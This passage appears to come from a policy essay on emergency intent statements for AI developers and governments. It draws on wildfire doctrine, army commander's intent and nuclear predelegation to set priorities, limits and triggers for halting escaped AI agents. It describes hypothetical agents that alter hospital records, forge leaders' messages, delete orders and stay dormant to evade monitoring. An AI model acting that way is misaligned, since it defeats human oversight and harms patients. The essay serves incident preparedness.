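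A lost lead has no market price, so an anxious official can set C as high as they like. If they value the damage to the country's position at $1 billion, the threshold in the coding example rises from 0.4% to more than 20%. At $5 billion, the threshold passes 100%, and the official would never order a halt, even with proof that the sabotage was real.

These figures make sense only if a halt would make the country lose its lead, and stopping one company's service for a weekend almost certainly would not. A government could therefore accept short halts without deciding its position on a long national pause. Divided ministers might also find short halts easier to agree on. A defence ministry and a consumer-safety agency may never agree on how fast the country should develop AI, but both could accept losing a few days when agents are loose in a hospital supplier's servers.

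The best counterexample to ranking safety first is a model that the armed forces are using. Switching off a system that tracks incoming missiles could lead to deaths within minutes, and a rival state might fake an AI incident to get it switched off. Since switching the system off could itself endanger people, "safety first" does not settle whether to do it. A government should probably leave such systems out of a general statement and give their operators separate orders.

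Unlike most companies, governments also often want foreign rivals to be unsure how they would respond to an attack, which gives them a reason to keep their public statements vague. But a government can still give a clear, classified text to its own duty officers, who would have to guess what it intends if they had only the public version.

An official also has to know whose safety counts. Escaped agents may do most of their damage abroad, possibly in a country the government regards as an adversary, and a warning could reveal something about the government's own AI industry. An official told only to "protect the public" could reasonably decide to warn nobody. "Protect people, here or abroad" would cover foreign victims, though ministers may find it harder to sign.

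## Priorities, limits and the acceptable end state

If a company's leaders had agreed to give up revenue to protect people outside the company, the two engineers with the escaped agents would know that they should act. They would still have to work out whether to save the evidence before stopping the test, how far they could go without permission, and when their work was done.

### Priorities for a developer

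A developer's priorities would probably include stopping the harm, securing the model's weights, preserving evidence, warning those affected and keeping vital services running. Hardly anyone would object to these aims, but recent proposals for handling AI incidents put different ones first.

Gruetzemacher starts with containment, or stopping the incident from growing. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal published to attract criticism, starts with preserving evidence, because the lab has the fastest access to it but also strong motives to settle quickly on a convenient explanation. In the first six hours, staff would secure logs, record which versions of the model and tests they were using, save every prompt and output, and pause access to the model if possible. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI security in critical infrastructure, adds legal reporting,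 continuity of service and a manual fallback, without ranking them.

These proposals have different incidents in mind. In the table below, everything after the first item in each list is only illustrative.

| List | Possible order | Incident it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first | Stop the harm, warn, secure the weights, preserve evidence, keep services running | Agents are active on an outsider's servers |
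| Evidence first | Preserve evidence, secure the weights, stop the harm, warn, keep services running | A model did something alarming in a test, with no sign of harm outside |
| Services first | Keep services running, stop the harm, warn, secure the weights, preserve evidence | Hospitals or power companies depend on the model |

A company could avoid keeping three lists by making "prevent serious harm to people" its top priority. That covers both patients whose records the agents are changing and patients whose hospital would lose a tool. American federal firefighters take a similar approach. Under the National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), protecting human life is "the single, overriding priority". Below that, fire managers weigh communities, property and natural resources case by case, based on health, safety and the cost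 of protection.

Military advice also favours a single top priority. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer suggested that army company commanders find theirs by completing the sentence "If we do nothing else during tomorrow's mission, we must". Dotterer advised commanders given conflicting missions to ask their superior which matters most, but conceded that the superior might not find this easy to answer.

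Leaders who want a full ranking can test it by comparing the items two at a time. Five items make ten pairs, but the items in many pairs rarely conflict, because one engineer can phone the records firm while the other stops the test. If leaders prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can express their preferences, and they will have to write down when each preference applies.

### How the order changes a decision

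Stopping the harm can conflict with preserving evidence. Suppose the agents have spent three hours changing drug doses in patients' records, at five records a minute. The engineers can stop the test immediately, which erases the only log of the changes, or spend ten minutes copying the log first.

If stopping the harm ranks higher, they end the test. This prevents the agents from altering another 50 records, but the hospitals have to check perhaps 200,000 records to find the 900 already changed. If preserving evidence ranks higher, the agents alter those 50 records too, but the hospitals get a list of all 950 and can start correcting them at once.

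With these invented figures, copying the log probably prevents more harm, so engineers who followed the harm-first list would make things worse. If the agents were switching off ventilators instead, waiting ten minutes would be indefensible. No fixed order of the two items is right in both cases.

Leaders can fix most of this by giving a reason for each item, such as "We keep evidence so that we can find and repair the damage." The engineers could then see that the log matters because of the patients. They would also need a default for when they can't tell which option is worse. It should probably be to stop the test, because arguing for ten minutes does as much damage as copying for the same time.

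The other priorities need reasons too. Model weights deserve a high rank because nobody can recall a stolen copy, but they are also the company's most valuable property, and staff could protect them for that reason while a victim waits for help. Vital services matter because people depend on them, but those services may not need this particular model. If a hospital can switch to an older model or to paper, stopping the model conflicts much less with keeping the hospital running.

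Engineers may need reassurance more than a reason to give a warning, because a warning can look like an admission of fault. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Leaders could adopt the same principle for private warnings. It wouldn't stop the records firm from suing, but the engineers would know that their own company didn't treat the call as an admission of fault.

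### Priorities for a government

A government would want to protect life, keep infrastructure working, establish the facts and keep in contact with other states. Establishing the facts can be urgent even while people are dying. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which officials could hardly choose a response without the facts.

RAND ran the exercise four times with current and former officials and analysts, who played the U.S. president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would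 have been very hard. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack.

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could tell duty officers to take such steps before the facts are clear, but to find out who was responsible before doing anything that depends on it. The term "no-regret" is too optimistic, though, since officials could easily regret isolating a data centre that a hospital relied on. A few sessions of role-play also show only what officials would ask for, which may differ from what would work.

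Contact with other states should start early, because it takes few resources and is hard to improvise. Players in all four runs said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a back channel set up beforehand would help. Xiyue also recommends using a pre-agreed technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that international organisations can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to reach consensus. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

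### What staff would need to follow the list

Some of these priorities would be useless without preparation. Staff told to preserve evidence, for example, need to know what that evidence includes. *SoK* lists the model, its data, prompts and outputs, the tools it had permission to use, and who had authority over its decisions. A company that saved only the weights would lose most of this evidence.

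Players in every RAND exercise wanted backups to keep critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care running. In one run, they also said they would need secure communications, because a rogue AI would probably have compromised the ordinary networks. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that developers prepare quick, flexible containment measures and regularly train staff to escalate warnings. If a company has no backup for a model that a hospital uses, its leaders should say so in the intent statement, so that an engineer doesn't spend half an hour looking for one.

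### Outcomes to avoid

Gary Klein, the psychologist who collected army intent statements, includes "anti-goals", or unwanted outcomes, among seven kinds of information that help people understand what someone wants. *Mindreading* (Batista, 2008) summarises the other six as the purpose, a picture of the desired result, the steps of the plan, the reasons for it, the key decisions and any constraints. Klein considered adding time and resources but left them out, because people who insist on the original schedule and budget are too inflexible when conditions change.

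A prohibition such as "Do not delete the model" forbids one action, while an anti-goal describes a result to avoid. The anti-goal "We do not want to end the night with the agents stopped and no idea where they have been" also covers wiping the logs, rebuilding a server too early, and other mistakes that whoever wrote it did not foresee. Another useful anti-goal would be "We do not want the victim to find out before we do", as the victim did in the Hugging Face case.

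One or two anti-goals might be more useful than another sentence about the company's purpose, since people far from a leader seem worst at recognising what that leader doesn't want. But staff still have to interpret an anti-goal, and an engineer could sincerely believe that deleting the model would not harm the investigation. A flat prohibition is better for the few actions that leaders never want duty staff to take alone.

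### Steps that someone can undo

Whether a step can be undone is a good starting point for deciding what staff may do by themselves.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | May duty staff do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a test or training run | Yes, at some cost in time and computing | Yes |
| Cancel credentials the agents are using | Yes, by issuing new ones | Yes |
| Shut off a model that hospitals use | They can restore the service but not undo injuries | Only if there is a fallback or the model is endangering people |
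| Privately warn a possible victim | No, but they can correct a mistake | Yes |
| Delete a model | No, unless a copy survives | No |
| Publicly accuse another state | No | No |

Duty staff should be allowed to send private warnings, even though a warning can't be taken back, because a mistaken one usually does the recipient little harm. They should be barred only from steps that are both hard to undo and capable of doing great harm.

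Deleting the model, which a frightened engineer might think is the safest choice, would achieve very little that a halt doesn't, because copies elsewhere would survive. It would also deprive investigators of their best means of understanding those copies. Similarly, an official who publicly blamed China on the first day of the RAND scenario would have damaged relations with the country whose help was needed a week later.

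Some steps are reversible only for a while. A hospital may cope without a model for six hours but not for three days, so the statement should set a deadline for renewing or ending the shutdown. Leaders also need to make clear that doing nothing can cause irreversible harm. An engineer could read "take no irreversible steps" as advice to wait, even though the agents might be doing permanent damage.

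Under a useful test in the federal firefighting handbook, officials standing in for an absent superior should consider how important the issue is, whether it could or should wait, and what the superior is known to prefer. Deleting a model can almost always wait until someone answers the phone, but stopping an attack often can't.

Larger interventions need more senior approval. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how much disruption they justify:

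- Class 0 allows measures up to the shutdown of a single data centre.
- Class 1 allows serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as cutting networks.
- Class 2 allows widespread emergency shutdowns, including power.

Gruetzemacher would move up a class only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the stronger response would cause. A developer's duty staff should stay well inside Class 0, since even one data centre may run services that people need. Some of the RAND players asked for rules of engagement for rogue AI, and a government could use similar classes to decide which official may order which response.

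### Fixed rules or general intent

The U.S. Forest Service had a similar dispute in 2005. Hollenshead, a national fire operations safety officer, had complained that the agency responded to criticism by adding more and more prescriptive policies, which left people confused and frustrated. The agency's *Fire Suppression* (June 2005) favoured judgement, with the slogan "Doctrine is about tools, not rules." It argued that fire is unpredictable and that a competent leader on the spot understands it better than a senior one at a distance.

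By November the agency had moved towards a compromise. In its final list of principles, the U.S. Forest Service (2005) stated that principles, unlike rules, take judgement to apply, and that firefighters rely on both.

Rules let colleagues and customers predict what an AI company's staff will do. A reviewer can easily check whether staff followed them, and an engineer who did is hard to blame. But rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw. A statement of intent covers more situations in fewer words, though it depends on how each reader interprets it.

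How much to rely on intent therefore depends on how often incidents fall outside the rules and how well staff understand what their leaders want. Nobody has good figures on how often AI companies face incidents their rules don't cover. In Shattuck's study, officers matched their commander's intent only about half the time at best, so staff should generally follow a rule where one fits and use the intent statement where none does.

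The harder case is a rule that applies to the situation but defeats its own purpose. Suppose staff must get a lawyer's approval before contacting outsiders, but no lawyer answers while the agents are still altering doses. The statement could let staff depart from a rule to protect people, as long as they write down their reasons and take only steps the statement already allows them to take alone. Leaders would have to accept that staff will sometimes depart from rules when they shouldn't.

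Reviewing decisions based on intent is harder but still possible. Under the Forest Service's principles, supervisors judge people on whether they followed the rules, applied the principles appropriately and used the available information properly. The last test matters most after an incident, when everyone knows the outcome.

### A default inside the statement

A statement of intent can also include a default action for people who have run out of time or cannot decide. In April 2026 the U.S. Interior Secretary directed that "direct suppression should remain the default", meaning that firefighters should normally attack the active edge of a fire, though they may occasionally use indirect methods. The department promised to support firefighters in assessing the risks themselves. For the engineers, an equivalent might be "If you are unsure, pause the run. Keep it going only if stopping would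 put people in danger." OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar default.

A default can also conflict with older guidance, as OpenAI's default does with its preference for minimal disruption. The handbook that reprints the Interior Secretary's direction also contains a 2001 policy that wildfire should play its natural ecological role "as nearly as possible". Fire managers can use local plans to reconcile the direction with the policy, but duty staff may not have time to do this. Leaders who add a default should therefore specify which older texts it overrides.

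Gruetzemacher recommends that an automatic safety mechanism disconnect the system if the mechanism itself is compromised. The same idea works for people. If staff can't tell whether an order to resume a run came from the chief executive, they should ignore it and leave the run paused.

Gruetzemacher also considers a far more drastic default for extreme cases. If nobody can reach the people who control critical infrastructure, a protocol might call for an emergency shutdown without further orders. An intent statement should not include this default. An attacker could set it off by cutting communications, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage.

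### What "under control" should mean

Staff also need to know when they have done enough. "The situation is under control" could mean that the agents have stopped, that the company knows why they escaped, or only that no one has reported a problem in the past hour.

Firefighters have defined similarly vague words as separate conditions. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) considers a fire contained when crews have completed a line around it that should stop it spreading. It considers the fire controlled when crews have also burned out the unburned areas next to the line and cooled the hotspots that threaten it enough that the line should hold under foreseeable conditions. *A Fire Contained, Controlled, and Out*, a public explainer, adds that a fire is out when crews have detected no smoke or hotspots inside the line for at least 48 hours.

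A developer could adapt the three terms as follows:

| Term | Conditions after an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Contained | Staff have stopped or disconnected every copy they know of, and affected outsiders report no new activity |
| Controlled | Staff have also closed the escape route and cancelled stolen credentials, and someone outside the team has checked both |
| Over | Monitors that could detect a surviving copy have found nothing for an agreed period, and an outside reviewer accepts the explanation |

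"Every copy they know of" may not include every copy that exists. In July, OpenAI found a version that its staff had missed. A list of copies should therefore come from the system that tracks running jobs, and someone should check it against other records.

The waiting period is also harder to set for AI than for fire. Suppose a surviving copy has a 10% chance of revealing itself on any given day. Responders would still have an 81% chance of missing it after two days, and would need 29 days to bring that below 5%. The 10% figure may itself be too optimistic. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could stay dormant until people relax their defences, in which case a quiet month would be almost no evidence of safety.

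The night shift can't wait a month. The firefighting handbook calls for a "clearly defined, attainable end state". For two engineers, that probably means "contained", with the evidence saved, the victims warned and a named person ready to take over. The rest of the company can pursue the longer list.

### Three acceptable endings

Most executives would want a crisis to end with the model back in service. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, advises organisations to harden a repaired model against further failures, then measure and document its performance before putting it back into production. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has fully verified that the threat is gone. This work can wait for working hours, so an engineer who may stop a model alone doesn't need the power to restart it alone, except perhaps to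 restore an older version for a hospital.

Companies should also record how they decided to restart, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the restart was careful or rushed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how well prepared authorities are for AI incidents, counts records of recovery, reactivation or verified corrective action as one sign of preparedness.

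Keeping the halt in place until an outside review is usually a better ending for duty staff, because they don't have to decide whether the danger has passed. Xiyue argues that the lab should reach a preliminary view quickly but should not certify its own account as final. The lab's report should separate what staff observed from what they inferred, rank the possible explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion, and record any disagreements. An independent evaluator would then need secure access to the evidence and the authority to recommend safeguards.

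A halt can drag on while customers leave and managers lose patience. Leaders should name a reviewer in advance, set a date for the first decision, and agree that the model stays off if the reviewer misses that date. Gruetzemacher considers an indefinite shutdown of infrastructure safe but very unlikely because of its cost. Permanently retiring one research model would cost far less, so a company should treat it as a real option.

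It makes sense for a developer to hand over to government when the problem has spread beyond its own systems. Under Xiyue's proposal, experts diagnose the problem while accountable officials decide whether to halt access, warn other labs or contact foreign governments. Unlike a company's engineers, the officials would have the legitimacy to impose burdens on the public.

However, they may not have a plan. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, notes that the U.S. has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China is further along on paper. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that set four severity levels for generative AI incidents and divide the response into four phases, ending with recovery and reconstruction.

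A handover should count only when a named official has explicitly accepted responsibility, has the evidence and knows what remains unresolved. An email to a government inbox should not be enough. Until the handover, the developer's staff keep working on the problem. They will probably have to help afterwards too, since most AI expertise is in private companies, as the RAND players observed.

A government needs its own conditions for ending an emergency. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves society's ability to change course, and would consider it inadequate if it concentrated power. So besides working hospitals and power grids, the conditions might include an expiry date for every emergency order.

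### When no acceptable ending is possible

Some incidents can't end well. If thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and offers response plans only for the first kind. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks incidents by severity and how hard they are to interrupt, from minor deviations to human extinction.

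These categories help people planning ahead, but two engineers at four in the morning can't tell an impossible situation from one that only looks hopeless. If they think they have already lost, they might give up, or delete everything in desperation. The statement's limits should therefore apply however bad things look, and it should describe a fallback that staff can maintain: "If you cannot end it, slow it down, warn the people it could hurt, and keep trying to reach us. Do not tell anyone it is over."

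For stolen weights, holding that position would mean securing the remaining copies, warning whoever the model could most easily be used against, and making sure someone in authority knows the theft can't be reversed. It may also be enough for recovery to begin. Gruetzemacher thinks recovery can start once a system is contained, even if it hasn't been eliminated, although it will be slower and more painful.

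## When the statement takes effect

Leaders who tell staff to keep trying to reach them also need to say how long staff should try before acting alone. The trigger specifies how many attempts staff must make, through which channels and for how long, who confirms that the attempts failed, and when the authority to act ends. These details matter because a leader who misses a call at night is usually asleep, so one unanswered call is not enough reason for staff to act alone.

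Nuclear planners had to solve the same problem, since an attack could kill everyone authorized to order a response. The British and American solutions are the best documented, although both governments keep much of the detail secret.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain always has a submarine armed with Trident nuclear missiles at sea. According to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies to take over if the prime minister dies. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was once the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command. Soon after taking office, each prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine captain, who may open it only if a devastating strike seems to have destroyed the government.

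Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* lists four possible orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian command. A list that the Guardian published in 2016 has separate entries for the two allies and does not include the order not to retaliate, which is one of the most important options.

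The government has said little publicly about the options. In July 2026 the ministry responded to a freedom-of-information request from the newsletter *20 Working Days* by saying that it held no information about them and referring the question to the Cabinet Office (Pashby, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*). In August the Cabinet Office replied that it held the information but would withhold it on national security grounds (Pashby, 2026, *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*). Neither reply confirms the reported list.

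| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The letters exist | Official, confirmed in 2015 |
| Nobody keeps a letter once a new one replaces it | Official, repeated in July 2026 |
| The Cabinet Office destroys old letters unread | Press |
| The captain must complete long checks before opening the letter | A former official, Gower |
| The letter contains one of four orders | Press |
| The checks include listening for BBC Radio 4 | Press |

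Gower describes the checks as exhaustive, with many steps that take considerable time, but doesn't list the steps. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. Even if the report is true, going on alert is a much less serious step than opening the letter.

The procedure used in 1983 on the earlier Polaris submarines is public. Captains had a second letter, from the commander of the fleet, which they could open after an evident nuclear attack or if all British naval transmissions had stopped for four hours. This letter listed the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter, so after four hours of silence a captain still had to check whether those conditions were met. A developer could also put the conditions for its statement to take effect on a separate page, so that security staff could correct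 a phone number without asking the chief executive to approve the company's priorities again.

A submarine captain can wait before acting, because the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire and retaliating a few days later would lose little. But the captain can't call London to check, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. Engineers can ask questions and get answers, but the harm they are trying to stop may grow every minute.

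### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

American planners worried more about delay. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in 1957 and instructions for a few top commanders in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

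Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, summarises a February 1957 draft that let commanders use the weapons if they were unable to get a decision from the president, or if they judged that there was no time to get one. They had to report any use to the president immediately. A commander can check the first condition by trying to call, but the second is an estimate that a frightened commander could easily get wrong.

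The later instructions to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, included three safeguards. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the authority applied only when the urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a stand-in. Commanders had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". It lasted only until they could communicate with either of them again.

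The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gave the Atlantic commander more practical directions. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. The commander could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible.

That assumption looks dangerous, because communications also fail in peacetime. In September 2026 a tethered balloon carrying a fallback radio antenna for Britain's Trident submarines broke up during a trial over Yorkshire. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether weather or sabotage was to blame, according to *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire* (Campbell, 2026). Anyone listening only to that link would have heard nothing, even though the government was working normally. Much of the text of the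 American procedure is still secret, but it may have required more evidence than silence, because Eisenhower wanted commanders to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred.

Eisenhower relied heavily on trust in a small group. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Eisenhower also asked a senior defence official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way. An AI company can hold a similar meeting, but it can't restrict its statement to so few people, because whoever is on shift has to know what triggers it.

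In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that under these "decisions-in-advance" a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack.

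*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that President Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964, but understood them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Notes from a meeting that month suggest that even the order of succession was unclear. Commanders who could not reach the president or vice president were to turn to McNamara, but there was no vice president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was legally next in line.

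Commanders' duty to seek the president's permission depended on how much damage the weapons would do, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (September 1964). They could act against bombers or an imminent missile attack from the sea without contacting him if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop. Before retaliating against the Soviet Union, they had to make every effort to reach him.

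The larger revision came in October 1968. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental and no matter which country was responsible. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a limited response against one country, and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, said of the old policy, "This was dangerous," according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting*. Johnson approved the changes the next day. They limited what commanders would do after losing contact, which can matter as much as how commanders confirm that contact is lost.

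### Acting too early and waiting too long

Bundy and McNamara both feared that a commander would act too early. Staff can also wait too long for leaders they can't reach, as Claymore's manager seems to have done during the Piper Alpha fire. A longer waiting time makes acting too early less likely but increases the harm when staff wait too long.

Take the agents that are altering five patients' records a minute. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no leader will answer all night. Otherwise, the first answer takes 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to come in any minute. With these invented figures, the trade-off looks like this:

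| Wait before acting | Chance that staff act although a leader would have answered later | Records altered during the wait if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 62% | 25 |
| 15 minutes | 38% | 75 |
| 30 minutes | 18% | 150 |
| 1 hour | 4% | 300 |
| 2 hours | 0.2% | 600 |

No waiting time eliminates both mistakes, so leaders have to decide which one they mind more. Let r be the chance that a leader answers in the next minute, V the average loss that the leader's decision would prevent, and h the harm done in that minute. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if:

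r × V > h

At the start, r is about 4%. After an hour of silence it is about 0.8%, because by then it is more likely that nobody will answer. If staff are considering a pause, and asking a leader first would save $50,000 on average, the first minute of waiting is worth $2,000. If they are considering deleting a model, and a leader's decision would save $500 million on average, the first minute is worth $20 million. After an hour, one more minute is worth $400 for the pause and $4 million for the deletion. The trigger should therefore set different waiting times for different steps.

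Leaders can reduce both mistakes by being easier to reach. Suppose a company lists five people who are authorized to decide, each with a 60% chance of answering within ten minutes. If staff page all five together, the chance that at least one answers in that time is 99%. Calling them one at a time, and waiting ten minutes for each, could take 50 minutes. The 99% figure assumes that the five are unreachable for unrelated reasons, so it would be far too high if they were all on the same flight or relied on the same phone system.

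Staff should use at least two channels that don't share a login, a network or a supplier, because five calls to one person can all fail for the same reason. The clock should start with the first page and keep running. Otherwise, nervous staff could always justify one more call.

### How a halt differs from a launch

Unlike launching a ballistic missile, pausing a training run is usually reversible. If an engineer pauses a run at 3:00 and the chief executive answers at 3:25 and disagrees, the company has lost 25 minutes of training. Engineers should therefore pause the run before calling the chief executive.

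Nuclear planners made a similar distinction. The Atlantic commander had to warn crews of aircraft sent to retaliate that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. According to Bundy's 1964 summary, commanders had more freedom where the weapons would do less damage, although a nuclear explosion over the sea is much harder to undo than a paused run.

The nuclear comparison is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers should wait before an ordinary halt. Permission for such a halt shouldn't depend on leaders being silent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already applies whether or not any leader is awake.

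The comparison is more useful for steps that nobody can fully undo, such as deleting a model, shutting off one that hospitals need, or pausing work when that would erase the only log. To limit the disruption from other pauses, staff should normally stop only the suspicious job.

Neither precedent shows that people would follow such a trigger correctly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no commander has acted on either arrangement. Both are best treated as carefully considered but unproven designs.

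### When silence is evidence

Engineers can learn something about an AI incident from complete silence. Suppose that intruders are active on one night in a thousand and knock out every channel on half of those nights, while ordinary faults knock out every channel on one night in a hundred. If every channel goes dead, the chance that intruders are present rises from 0.1% to about 5%. That is well above the 0.4% at which the developer of the coding model should halt, but far too low to justify a drastic step.

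An unanswered phone is much weaker evidence. If leaders miss calls on one in five ordinary nights, an unanswered call raises the chance of an intrusion to only about 0.3%. Staff should therefore note whether the phone rang or the line was dead.

Someone could also cut the communication channels deliberately to make staff act alone. An intent statement should therefore require separate evidence of danger before staff take any step that is hard to undo. If losing contact were enough to trigger the statement, an attacker who disabled the pager system could get a hospital's model shut off.

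### Forged and missing orders

In an AI crisis, a reply that seems to come from a leader may be fake. Agents with stolen credentials could fake chat messages and imitate the leader's voice, and they might know private details from old messages, so a familiar voice on the phone is not enough to confirm the leader's identity.

Because any launch order might be false, two officers on a British submarine, neither of them the captain, authenticate the prime minister's message and decode it with two separate sets of codes, Gower explains. A developer could more simply give leaders and the duty desk matching paper cards with one-time codes. The codes should never be stored on a networked computer, where agents could read them.

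How strictly staff check an order should depend on the harm a forged one could do. A forged order to pause a test would waste some time, so staff can obey it first and verify it afterwards. They must check the code before obeying an order to resume. Some orders to stop are also risky. If staff obeyed a forged order to stop the monitoring system, they would be unable to see what the agents were doing. Before obeying, staff should verify any order that makes the agents harder to watch or control, and any order to shut off a service that people's safety depends on.

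The agents can also delete real orders, such as a leader's message to "cut the network," before engineers see them. Engineers can safely acknowledge the orders they receive, unlike a submarine on patrol, so they should repeat each one back through a second channel. A leader who hears nothing back should assume that the order never arrived.

Government duty officers may also receive false warnings. A caller claiming to be from a developer's security team could try to get a rival's service shut down. The government and the developers should exchange call-back numbers and codes beforehand, and officials should use those numbers instead of any the caller gives them.

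### A trigger for an AI crisis

A developer's trigger could use the following settings. The waiting times are only suggestions. Each setting assumes that staff have evidence of danger and have paged every listed leader at once.

| Step | Silence required | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a test or training run | None | Nobody |
| Privately warn a likely victim | 15 minutes | A second member of staff |
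| Shut off a model that hospitals use | 15 minutes if the hospitals have a fallback; none if the model is endangering people | A second member of staff |
| Delete a model or publicly accuse another state | No amount is enough | Not applicable |

The second person checks that the calls went out, that the channels were working, and that the evidence of danger is not just a misread alert. If only one person is on shift, a colleague elsewhere can do this by phone. If no colleague answers within the 15 minutes either, the engineer should still send the warning.

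Fifteen minutes may be too long for a victim who is losing data quickly. A company whose leaders almost always answer within five minutes could set a shorter limit, since a longer silence would be a strong sign that nobody will respond. It can test how quickly they answer by paging them without notice on a few weekends and recording the times.

The authority Eisenhower gave commanders was to end once communication became possible. Under the same wording, a company's staff could lose their authority as soon as the chief executive answered the phone, even if the chief executive couldn't decide or asked for ten minutes to think while the AI agents carried on. It would be better for the authority to end when a listed leader has proved their identity and explicitly taken over the decision. Until then, staff should record each step they take and report it on every working channel, as the 1957 draft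 required commanders to do after the fact.

A fixed expiry time would be risky because the authority could run out while the agents were still active and the leaders still missing. The halt should also remain in force after the authority that allowed it ends. Otherwise, a half-awake executive who said only "I'm on it" might accidentally restart the run.

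## Who should sign, and what a signature does

A trigger specifies when an engineer may act alone. The engineer will also want to know who gave that permission and whether it will be honored afterward, both of which depend on who signed the statement.

A signature can do four jobs:

- show that a leader wrote the text and means it
- pass on legal authority, if the signer has any to give
- commit the signer to back people who act on the text
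- record, when the recipient signs too, that they have read it and accept the role

One signature rarely does all of this. A company lawyer could validly sign over the power to halt a run without staff learning what the chief executive wants. A chief executive could sign a sincere paragraph without promising anything about whom the company will blame.

### Why commanders write their own

Commanders in the U.S. Army prepare their intent personally. A staff officer can work out how to move a division but can't decide what the commander wants. The Army's manual explains the practice by quoting the British field marshal William Slim, who never wrote a full operation order during the Second World War because someone on his staff could always do it better. Slim did write the intention himself, because it was "the one overriding expression of will" that every other part of the order had to serve.

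At an AI company, lawyers and communications staff would probably write the first draft. Lawyers should check the text, but if the chief executive approves it without helping to write it, staff will learn what the lawyers thought was safe to sign rather than what the chief executive intends to do.

The manual also says that commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what subordinates do with delegated authority. They are to accept good-faith mistakes in training and support sound decisions afterwards. That may be too narrow to protect an engineer who halts a flagship run over a false alarm, because that mistake happens on the job. A 1941 Army manual went further and warned that inaction would bring "more severe censure than an error of judgment". A company's leaders could sign a similar statement.

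### The wildfire letter

American wildfire agencies transfer authority by letter. When a visiting team takes over a fire, only the agency administrator, who is responsible for the land, can delegate authority to the team's incident commander. Under an older guide, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Delegation of Authority*, the team takes charge only after it receives a signed letter that both sides find acceptable.

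The National Interagency Fire Center's *Sample Delegations of Authority Agency Administrator to IMT and Leader's Intent* (2023) includes a worked example for a fire in Colorado. The administrator's letter gives the incident commander, Bill Jones, authority to manage the fire from 6 p.m. on May 20, 2005. It lists 12 considerations, beginning with the safety of firefighters and the public. Two days later, a signed amendment allows tracked vehicles to protect a cabin. If someone later complained about the tracks, both sides could check what the administrator had permitted and from what hour.

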